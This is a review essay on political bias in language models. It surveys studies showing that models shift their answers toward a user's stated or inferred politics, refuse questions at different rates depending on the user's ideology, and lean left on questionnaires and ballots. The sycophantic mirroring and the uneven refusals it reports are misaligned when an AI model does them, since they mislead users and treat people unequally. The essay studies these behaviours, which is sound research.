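A model given a persona answers as someone else. Clues in the prompt about who is asking can also change the answer, even when the model has no persona.

Sycophancy, giving the answer the asker is expected to want, probably comes in part from post-training, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. But adjusting to the user is not always sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "perspective sycophancy" only for replies that mirror a user's viewpoint excessively. If a user asks which party fits their views, the answer should depend on those views. Giving a conservative and a liberal opposite answers about whether abortion should be legal is much harder to justify.

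A bare multiple-choice question can suggest who is asking even though it doesn't mention the asker, because few ordinary users send a chatbot a survey question and demand a single letter in reply. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) had six models describe the person most likely to be asking such questions. In 94% of the 353 descriptions, the models identified a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and in 91% they cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. A ballot that requires a reply in JSON probably gives a similar impression.

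### Conservative and progressive askers

Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a survey for which they also had answers from real Democrats and Republicans. The main experiment collected 30,990 responses.

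All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when they had no information about the asker. The researchers then repeated the two shorter questionnaires and the 500 panel questions that most divided the parties, adding a sentence about the asker. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another used "a progressive Democrat" instead.

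For each panel question, they measured how far the model's answer was from the answers of each party's supporters. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of answers would have to move along the ordered options to match the other. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic supporters.

| Stated asker | Questions closer to Democrats, range across models |
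|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved into the right half of the scale, and GPT-4o stayed on the left. An asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI changed each model's share by at most five points, so the models weren't simply reacting to any added sentence.

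Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative asker moved the answers by an average distance of 0.081, eight times as far as the progressive asker's 0.010. The ratio is unstable because 0.010 is so close to zero. When they ran the questions four times, the progressive asker's average effect on the distance to Democrats rounded to 0.000. Measured by the share of questions, the progressive asker produced an increase of 10 to 17 points, which makes the conservative effect perhaps three times as large. But the conservative asker had the larger effect in every model, including in a run at temperature 0.

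### How much of the lean depends on the asker

The progressive asker may have had little effect because the answers had little room to move further left. If a model is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 percentage points but fall by as many as 75.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept this ceiling as part of the explanation. They found that the models that leaned furthest left when no asker was stated shifted most to the right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and least to the left for the progressive one (−0.79). They see this as evidence against a fixed ideology, because a model committed to left-wing positions should have resisted the conservative cue. With only six models, however, neither correlation quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The first would also appear if the conservative cue brought every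 model to about the same position, since the models that started further left would have further to move.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how much the ceiling matters. At the middle of each range in the table, the log-odds of being closer to Democrats are 1.0 with no stated asker, 2.1 with the progressive and −0.9 with the conservative. On this scale, the conservative's effect is less than twice the progressive's. If the two cues were equally strong in opposite directions, the position without any influence from the asker would be halfway between their log-odds, at about 0.6, or 64% of questions closer to Democrats. A presumed left-leaning asker would then account for some of the lean but not all of it. Nobody knows whether "progressive Democrat" and "conservative Republican" are equally strong cues for a model, and this is hard to check.

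Another possible explanation is that the models take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, which would make the cue a kind of persona. Törnberg and Schimmel think this almost certainly contributes to the effect. Two of their other askers are less ambiguous because they mention only working for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the Center for American Progress, a progressive one. These askers produced the same lopsided pattern on a smaller scale, which is good evidence that the models respond to the asker and not only to an apparent instruction.

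Törnberg and Schimmel also tested what the models assume about the asker when the prompt doesn't describe one. On the 30 most partisan panel questions, each model had to say, before answering, which option the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models named the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time and the one favoured by Republicans 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time with the progressive asker and 19% with the conservative one. The researchers conclude that a standard test of political bias partly measures sycophancy towards a presumed researcher who expects left-wing answers.

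The 75% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A model that treats one answer as correct may predict that the asker wants to hear the correct answer. Its prediction about the asker would then result from its lean instead of causing it. The open-ended descriptions also put the typical asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

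Another of their checks suggests that presuming the asker is a researcher has a limited effect on the answers. On the same 30 questions, they introduced the asker as a student doing homework, an "ordinary American" answering a survey, or a retiree filling one in. The student made almost no difference. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers away from Democrats by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, the retiree should have reduced the lean by more. But two of these introductions still mention a survey, and the models may not treat any of the three askers as politically neutral.

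Törnberg and Schimmel write that the left-wing lean is real under the usual prompts, that a neutral prompt is hard to define, and that they haven't shown that the lean would disappear under one. A simple tendency to agree can't explain their results on the Political Compass Test. By their count, agreeing is the right-wing answer to 36 of its propositions and the left-wing answer to only 20, so a model that agreed with everything would score on the right.

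Earlier results are ambiguous in the same way. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, then asked about other subjects. Without any such information, ChatGPT's answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users. It might answer unknown users as if they were on the left, or it might lean left by default and change its answers little for left-leaning users.

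*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, in both real and synthetic conversations. This is compatible with the larger effect of conservative askers if we separate how far an answer moves from where it ends up. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the conservative moved the answers further, but the models still sided with the progressive's party more often (85–93% of questions) than with the conservative's (roughly 57–86%).

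Users' wording can change a model's answer even when they don't state their politics. In their study of ideological mimicry, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in otherwise matching questions. Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The terms may influence a model by hinting at the asker's politics, but they also describe the subject differently, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the asker.

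### Which users get an answer

A user's politics can also affect whether a model takes a position at all. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, calls this *engagement* and distinguishes it from *stance*, the position a model takes when it answers. Questionnaire results that exclude refusals measure only stance.

Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and assigned the user's views at random. In the abortion conversations, most users first explained that they were deciding whom to vote for and then revealed their opinion over several messages. The strongly conservative user called abortion murder and wanted to ban it without exceptions, while the strongly liberal user wanted it to be legal, "full stop". Two other users were moderate and one was undecided, and in some conversations the user revealed nothing. Every user then asked, "So should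 abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer and scored its stance from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted an answer as a refusal if it described both sides without endorsing a view, but as a position if it said that, in the system's own view, both sides had merit. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main abortion results hold with either one's scores alone.

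| System | Answers refused | Average stance, lowest to highest user group | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate | Selective abstainer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No positions | Abstainer |

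An *engager* answers most users and shifts its answers towards their views. A *conditional engager* usually declines but adapts to the user when it does answer. A *selective abstainer* answers some groups of users much more often than others, and an *abstainer* declines to answer nearly everyone. Timoneda's fifth type, the *fixed position*, gives everyone the same answer, as most of the systems did on climate change.

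GPT told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Grok's answers to strongly conservative users supported an almost total ban, while its answers to liberals were near the middle of the scale, slightly on the restrictive side. Gemma refused to answer all 900 times it was asked.

Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda treats this as unequal treatment by political identity, but what the scripted users said could also explain it. When the strongly conservative user demanded an abortion ban without exceptions, all of Claude's replies argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman. The strongly liberal script contains no demand with such an obvious medical danger. Claude also rarely took a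 position with the moderately conservative user, who wanted restrictions but no ban. Testing a strongly conservative user who accepted those exceptions would help show whether Claude was responding to the user's politics or to the danger.

An ordinary bias score doesn't show these differences because of most systems' refusals. If a researcher scores each refusal as 5, every system except GPT looks fairly centrist. Testing without describing a user would reveal even less, since five of the six systems refused at least 98% of the time when no user was described.

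The refusals also make the results on stance less certain. Grok's results are based on only 122 answers, and the answers it refused to give could in principle reverse the pattern. GPT answered so often that its movement towards the user remains even if every refusal is given the score that most weakens the result.

A system may also express a position before it declines to take one. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions, but it had already replied to the user's opinions. Its replies to the last opinion averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones, a difference that a researcher would miss by scoring only the final answer.

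When users gave their views on pineapple on pizza, all six systems shifted their answers towards those views, Gemma more than most, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain the systems' restraint on abortion. A system's type can also change with the subject. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time, with no difference between users, while DeepSeek answered most users and adapted its answers to them.

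Timoneda had run the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. Grok 3 adapted to both liberal and conservative users. When it took a position, it averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. It took a position with strongly conservative users only twice, and both times it supported a complete ban. Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives but no longer to liberals, and its average for strongly liberal users was between 3.9 and 4.7 on each of the three questions.

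The two versions also took positions with different users. After the second request for a direct answer, Grok 3 took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones. Grok 4.3 did so with 62% of moderately conservative users and 32% of strongly conservative ones. Yet with refusals scored as 5, the overall average barely changed, from 5.10 to 4.72. The comparison relies on a single judge and can't show whether xAI intended the change.

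### Refusals by the user's politics

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that several models refused conservative users more often than liberal ones. Before each survey question, they gave the model a short biography of the user that stated an ideology, race, gender, age and level of education. The table shows how often three of the models refused on the first attempt.

| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
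|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

In both Llama models, the gap between conservative and liberal users appeared on every topic, so it doesn't come from a few sensitive questions. Haiku refused neutral users least, which suggests that either political label made it more likely to refuse, though the conservative one had the larger effect. Even after retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave no usable rating for 47% of prompts with conservative users and 37% of those with liberal users. Most of the other models hardly ever refused.

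The result for Haiku is the opposite of Timoneda's for Claude Opus, which answered strongly conservative users most often. The two models also had different tasks. Haiku had to choose a rating on a five-point scale after reading a biography, while Opus talked with a user who argued for a position. These results don't show that Claude models in general favour or avoid conservative users.

A model may refuse different questions for conservative and liberal users, which can distort a comparison of the stances it expresses to each group. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues checked this by comparing only questions that a model had answered for users of each ideology. The answers of the models they kept in the analysis still moved towards the user's politics.

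*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of a user's political label from the effect of an opinion the user states. It recorded refusal rates mostly below 1%. Timoneda's much higher rates include balanced answers that many other studies would not count as refusals.

### A candidate ballot with a stated asker

No known study has had models vote for named candidates while varying who was asking. The experiments above used policy questions, so applying their results to candidate votes is an inference.

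In their study of the 2024 election, Cen and colleagues repeated their questions about the candidates' traits with opening sentences such as "I am a Democrat". They found that, across the whole survey, such additions changed the answers of Gemini models most, followed by Claude and GPT models. But their candidate scores average over every version of a question, so they don't show whether the models named different candidates to self-described Democrats and Republicans. The data are public, so a new analysis could check this.

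Two other studies varied the user but measured something other than a model's own vote. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) found that a user's stated partisan identity could change a candidate's exposure in an answer by up to 11.6 percentage points. This measure counts favourable and unfavourable mentions alike.

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked models to recommend a party in Japan's 2026 election. A user's policy views changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for demographic details. Voting advice should depend on what the voter wants, so this isn't necessarily sycophancy. When the user stated no policy view, GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 66%, far more than when the user stated one.

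A conservative asker would plausibly shift candidate votes too, since the model must make a bare choice on a ballot, much as it does on the questionnaires. But a result from policy questions could easily fail to carry over to a ballot, because even closely related ballots can give opposite results. In Potter and colleagues' second ballot, run after Harris had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose Harris over Trump every time. On their ballot between an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican, it always chose the Republican.

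A direct test would give several current models the same two names and change only the sentence about the asker. The askers should include a conservative, a progressive, someone with no stated politics and a researcher, and one version of the prompt should not mention the asker. "I am a conservative Republican" would be better than "As a conservative Republican", which could act as an instruction to role-play one. Whoever runs the test should list the names in both orders, include "neither" as an option in only some runs, and report refusals separately for each asker.

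The choice of candidates matters too, because a strong preference for one of them can hide the effect of the asker. Suppose a model's log-odds for Biden are 3.5 with no stated asker, and that a progressive asker raises them by 2 and a conservative asker lowers them by 2. At a temperature of 1, Biden would receive 97% of the votes with no stated asker, over 99% with the progressive and 82% with the conservative. From the vote counts, only the conservative would seem to matter. Token probabilities would show that the two shifts are equal. If they aren't available, a closer contest would help. Ricciuti's Italian ballot, on which Mistral Large split 49 to 51, is one example, provided that the split didn't come from the order of the names.

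## Whether the vote predicts a model's other political answers

A candidate ballot would be a convenient measure of a model's politics if it predicted the model's behaviour on other tasks. A model that votes for Democrats should then also favour their positions on policy questions, write about them more kindly and take their side in conversation. Ideally the vote split would also predict how strongly the model leans, so that a model that splits its ballots 60–40 would lean less on other tasks than one that always picks the same candidate.

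The 2024 ballot can test only whether the vote predicts the direction of a model's other political answers, not how strongly they lean. Sixteen of the 18 models each gave Biden all 100 votes, so the count can't distinguish between those 16, however much their other answers differ.

### What the models wrote about Biden and Trump

Potter and colleagues measured the length and tone of the models' 48,600 answers about the two candidates' policies, as well as refusals, which favoured Biden. To score tone, they replaced the candidates' names with letters and then used a program that looks up words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms.

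| Question | Words, Biden | Words, Trump | Tone, Biden | Tone, Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the policies are | – | – | 0.300 | 0.117 |
| Their positive effects | 170 | 147 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| Their negative effects | 144 | 165 | −0.046 | −0.120 |

On average, the models' answers favored the same candidate as their votes. They wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies and the harms of Trump's, and their tone was warmer towards Biden on all three questions.

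Refusals may also explain some of the difference in length. The models refused 36% of the questions about the harms of Biden's policies and 17% of those about Trump's. Assuming that the averages include refusals and that a refusal takes about 40 words, the remaining answers averaged about 201 words for Biden's harms and 190 for Trump's, which reverses the gap. The same correction leaves most of the gap on benefits, at about 195 words to 175.

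The tone scores have a different weakness, because a word-counting program can't separate a model's attitude from the subject it is describing. An accurate description of mass deportation probably contains more negative words than one of a building programme. On the question of what the policies are, the gap in tone was 0.127 for the three base models and 0.184 for their instruction-tuned versions, so much of it may come from the vocabulary of the policies. On harms, the gap grew from 0.012 in the base models to 0.117 in the tuned versions, which is harder to explain by vocabulary.

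Potter and colleagues also tried to change the lean by adjusting the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity in two Llama 3.1 models while each played a politically independent person and then a typical Democrat, and pushed it towards the independent pattern. They found this pattern using political quiz questions and short policy speeches, but no ballots. Yet when asked to choose between Biden and Trump, the smaller model chose Biden before the adjustment and answered "neither" after it. The adjusted model also stopped taking sides on punishment and taxes.

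This hints that the vote and the policy answers have a common cause. But that cause could be a general readiness to take sides, since the adjusted model stopped choosing altogether. The researchers also show only a few examples, and they chose the strength of the adjustment by reading the model's replies.

### Conversations with voters

In a conversation, unlike on a ballot, a model can praise one candidate's record on trade and the other's on healthcare. Potter and colleagues recruited 935 registered American voters in May and June 2024. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240, the control group, wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a chatbot.

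All three models favoured Biden in these conversations, whichever candidate the voter supported, though more strongly with Biden's supporters. Llama favoured him most and GPT-4 least. Each had voted for him 100 times out of 100, so their votes did not predict this ranking. The ranking depends on ratings by Claude 3 Opus, one of the three models. To check Claude's ratings, the researchers had it rate what the participants wrote, and its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' stated support.

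The voters moved towards Biden as well.

| | Biden | Trump | Undecided | Biden's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 317 | 312 | 66 | 0.7 points |
| After the conversation | 333 | 301 | 61 | 4.6 points |

Only 36 people changed their vote or became undecided. Sixteen of the 66 undecided voters moved to Biden and two to Trump. Talking to a model raised voters' average preference for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points compared with the control group.

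The size of this effect is a poor measure of a model's lean. GPT-4 favoured Biden least in its text but had the largest estimated effect, although the three estimates are too close to rank the models reliably. Some Trump supporters reacted against replies they found biased, and 15 of them ended up supporting him more strongly. Ratings of both candidates rose, Biden's by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale and Trump's by 0.12, so the conversations weren't pure advocacy.

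These conversations also may not show how a model behaves without special instructions. To make the discussion livelier, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to include "your own subjective thoughts" on Biden's and Trump's policies in every reply, and not to reveal that they had been told to. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but the instruction kept the models from staying neutral, much as the ballot does. The agreement between the two tests therefore shows that a model made to give an opinion in one format gives a similar one in another.

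A later experiment, in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested persuasion without such an instruction. In it, 1,523 Americans considered proposals on guns, immigration, policing and taxes, in many cases after a three-minute chat with a model. The researchers picked models whose survey answers on that topic were especially liberal or conservative. Models told only to stay on the topic and behave naturally had no detectable effect on people's views (an estimated −0.2 percentage points). The effect was 10.6 points larger when the researchers told models to argue for one side.

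Opinions on policies may be easier or harder to change than votes, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But they make it plausible that the instruction to share opinions caused some of the shift towards Biden. The null result shows only that the unprompted models' text barely changed people's views, and the text may still have been unbalanced.

### A questionnaire and 48 referendums

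Answers about Biden and Trump can test only whether a preference between those two men carries over from one task to another. Barmettler tested the broader question of whether a model's politics stay the same across tasks, comparing two kinds of policy answers in Switzerland.

The first came from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. Models answered its policy questions with "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", and Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament who had answered the same questions. The second came from the 48 referendums described earlier, on which eight leading models gave usable yes-or-no votes. He compared these votes with the recommendations of the six main parties.

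On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the left and least with the right. For each of the eight models that took both tests, Barmettler calculated the correlation between a party's position from left to right and the model's agreement with it. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. All eight correlations shifted in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 128 times. On the referendums, most models agreed with the Centre party more than with any other. The models were 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to the Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to the Centre on the referendums.

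A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right in the referendums (a correlation of −0.25). This is much weaker evidence than the shift in the averages, because with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.55. The 66 models also differed from one another on the questionnaire less than the members of most single parties do, and such small differences are unlikely to predict answers on another test.

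Reducing the four answer options to two is a more serious problem. It can reverse which side a model agrees with more, although Barmettler argues that it can only lower the overall level of agreement. Suppose a left-wing party answers "yes" to ten questions and a right-wing party answers "no" to all of them, while a model answers "yes" to four and "rather no" to six. Under his formula, which penalises large disagreements most, the model agrees 66% with the left-wing party and 56% with the right-wing one. Reducing the same answers to yes and no changes agreement to 40% with the left-wing party and 60% with the right-wing one.

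So the reversal could occur without any change of opinion if models' left-wing answers are strong and their right-wing answers are weak. There is no evidence that this happened in Switzerland, but reducing the existing questionnaire answers to yes or no would be an easy way to check. The 48 referendums also covered different proposals from the questionnaire, which could explain part of the shift.

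Votes can also mislead when a model rejects nearly every proposal. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums (94%). It rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one. Mistral Large voted no on 40. If a model always votes no, its agreement with a party equals the share of referendums on which that party recommended a no, so that agreement doesn't measure the model's ideology. The Swiss left more often recommends change, so a model that rejects everything will look closer to the centre and right.

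Barmettler calls this an aversion to change and considers it the most promising explanation for the overall shift. It fits Grok fairly well but Mistral less well, because Mistral mostly voted yes when he asked in Romansh, and a real aversion to change shouldn't depend on the language. It also doesn't easily explain the other six models, which voted yes on 45% to 65% of the referendums in German.

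Memory is a simpler explanation for some of them. GPT-5.4 voted with the actual majority on 47 of the 48 referendums, most of which had probably received press coverage before its training ended. Barmettler replies that remembering results would not determine which party a model agrees with, but this is true only if all parties win about equally often. Centre parties probably win more often than others, so a model that only repeated the results would look centrist. He found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but the two models whose figures he gives were each tested on only eight such referendums, and both did slightly worse on them.

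Concrete proposals don't always move models towards the centre. On the parliamentary motions that Chen and colleagues used, models agreed most with left-wing parties even when no party was named. A short motion may explain a proposal's drawbacks less fully than a referendum booklet does, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a left-wing lean disappears whenever the question is practical.

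Neither Swiss test includes a vote for a candidate. But if a model's answers to a questionnaire and its votes in a set of referendums reflect different political positions, no vote for a candidate could accurately predict both.

### Different positions on different topics

A model can also hold different positions within a single questionnaire. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares 43 models with real American legislators, Supreme Court justices and survey participants by placing them on the same scales. The researchers told the models to vote as a member of Congress on 1,221 bills, rule as a Supreme Court justice on 1,749 cases, and answer 46 policy questions as a voter.

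Most models looked fairly moderate compared with members of Congress, but every model was on the Democratic side when compared with voters. The two tests also ranked the models differently from left to right, even though both were about policy and were run by the same researchers. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative when voting on bills and among the most liberal when answering as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE went the other way. The role in the prompt may have contributed to these differences, since any persona can affect a model's answers.

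The averages also hide large differences between topics. GPT-4o's answers were close to a strong Democrat's on nearly everything. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Among the eight models the researchers examine most closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini on climate.

The researchers' figures only partly support their claim that the models' moderate averages result from strongly partisan positions offsetting one another. Across all models and topics, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most of the variation is therefore between very liberal and moderately liberal positions. A large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, climate, welfare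 and public spending, but most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on guns, immigration and taxes.

Their measure of consistency leads to a similar conclusion. It codes each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then takes the variance. The models' variance averages 0.60, which is equivalent to giving about 82% of answers on one side. The equivalent is about 81% for strong partisans and 73% for the median voter, so the models were about as consistent as strong partisans.

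A single vote reduces such a profile to one number. The next table uses four invented models. Each figure shows how much a topic adds to the log-odds of a vote for the Democrat, and the last column gives the vote share at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Healthcare | Climate | Immigration | Policing | Total | Democratic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly liberal on everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
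| Strongly liberal, except on policing | 3 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 98% |
| Strong views that cancel out | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 50% |
| No views | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The ballot doesn't distinguish the first model from the second, although they would give opposite answers about policing, or the third from the fourth. Someone who used the third model to write about immigration would get a conservative text, which they couldn't have predicted from its even vote. Real ballots reveal even less about a model's positions, because the candidates' names, fame and conduct also affect the vote.

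Since the real models' positions were mostly liberal, their totals would usually favour the Democrat. One would therefore expect landslides from these profiles even if the candidates' names had no effect of their own. But one can't tell from a landslide which topics produced it or where the exceptions are.

### Answers to ordinary questions

Because few people ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* tests models on more ordinary requests, taken from 1,019 political conversations that American users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers put the users' questions to five newer models, and three other models judged whether each answer was conservative, neutral or liberal. The table covers the 883 conversations with valid judgments from all three judges, and each answer has the label that at least two of them chose.

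| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, the direction most candidate ballots would predict. But at least 64% of each model's answers were neutral, whereas forced ballots have often produced majorities of 97% or more for the Democrat. Even a vote share of 100% therefore doesn't measure how often a user will notice a lean.

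Grok 4.1 Fast's votes leaned the opposite way from its answers to real users. In Opper's informal polls, it chose Trump over both Harris and Biden, and the Republicans over the Democrats. Its answers to users were liberal more often than conservative, especially on criminal justice and economic systems, though they were conservative more often on war and surveillance. Each poll recorded one vote, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model with such mixed views could easily vote for either side.

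The labels are uncertain. The judges agreed only moderately, and all three came from companies whose models they were judging. *Navigating the digital spectrum* also reports that automated judges did not agree reliably on subjective properties of text. About a third of Grok's conservative answers were replies to prompts about alternative histories of Nazi Germany, which are weak evidence of its leanings on American politics.

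Results were similar for writing tasks from the Swedish election campaign. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* analyses 148,302 texts covering 77 kinds of writing task and three ways of framing the request. All six models tested were closest to the Social Democrats, but the researchers conclude that none had a clear party preference, because each model's stance depended on the issue and the task. Both findings can hold because one party has to come closest, even if its advantage is small. If the models had to vote, a small but consistent advantage could give the Social Democrats a large majority of the votes.

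### Judgments of presidential actions

Some political judgments vary much less. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots to score 40 actions by the last four American administrations, twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. He used the ordinary chat services of Mistral, Gemini and Claude, with three versions or settings of Claude. The scale ran from −5, a very large harm to the American population over 50 years, to +5, a very large benefit.

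| Administration | Average score |
|---|---|
| Obama | +2.65 |
| Biden | +2.04 |
| Trump, first term | −0.67 |
| Trump, second term | −2.95 |

All five chatbot configurations ranked the administrations in this order and agreed on which averages were positive. When two different configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in only about 4% of cases and differed by more than one point in 12%.

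A ballot between Biden and Trump would have predicted the overall direction but not the 2.3-point gap between Trump's two terms, which is nearly as large as the 2.7-point gap between Biden and Trump's first term. Trump's name and party are the same in both terms, so the chatbots must also have been responding to something else, most likely the actions themselves.

Every item named the administration responsible, and Vasilyev did not test a version without the name, so how much it contributed to the scores is unknown. The descriptions could also have influenced the scores. One credits Biden's vaccination campaign with saving several hundred thousand lives, and another refers to a "federal workforce purge" under Trump. Claude Opus 5 helped choose the 40 actions and was also one of the models that scored them.

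Vasilyev points out that the chatbots could agree on incorrect scores, since models trained on similar text may share the same errors. Their agreement also doesn't show that the scores measure partisanship, because even an impartial judge would give one administration's actions lower scores if they really did more harm. The prompt asked for a judgment based on evidence, and there is no accepted set of correct scores for distinguishing an accurate assessment from a political preference.

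The scores also shifted when the companies changed their services. After Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service on September 27, its average absolute score for the presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. On five days in mid-September, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting scored 14% of the actions zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before September 22. The interface showed no notice of that change, and its cause is unknown. A researcher who collects votes one week and policy answers the next could therefore be comparing two different systems with the same name.

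## What chatbots tell voters who ask whom to choose

A voter who wants help from a chatbot may mention an issue, upload a photograph of the ballot, or ask again after the chatbot declines. Voters rarely send two names and a required reply format, which is how forced-choice tests are written. The chatbot may also search the web, follow hidden instructions from its developer, and draw on earlier conversations with the voter. A model that names the same candidate every time it is forced to choose could therefore refuse to advise most voters, or recommend different parties to different people.

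The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults, depending on the question, said they had used AI for election information.

### ChatGPT in voters' own accounts

Most election tests only simulate users. MIT's LLM Election Observatory, for example, sends chatbots the same questions every few days and varies the location, party and identity of the imagined user (Abazorius, *Q&A*, 2026). The Princeton researchers who run the Algorithms+Elections Project object that such tests usually go through a developer interface, so they miss how the consumer product adapts to a real person.

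The Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. From October 31 to November 3, 2026, the last days before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's account and recorded the replies. Some questions were requests for voting advice, for instance on behalf of a Texan who cared most about the cost of living. Others were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off.

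ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, or about 0.35%. Both recommendations came with memory on, but even if memory made no difference, both would come with it on one time in four. By contrast, when Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol through the developer interface that same month and told it not to hedge, the model named a candidate in more than three-quarters of its answers.

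The researchers also looked for slant in answers that recommended nobody. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order, without knowing which ones used memory. ChatGPT's replies vary from run to run even when the settings stay the same, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

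memory effect = average gap in slant between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Switching memory on also moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. This is far smaller than the shifts in experiments where users state their politics in the question, perhaps because earlier conversations often contain only indirect hints about them.

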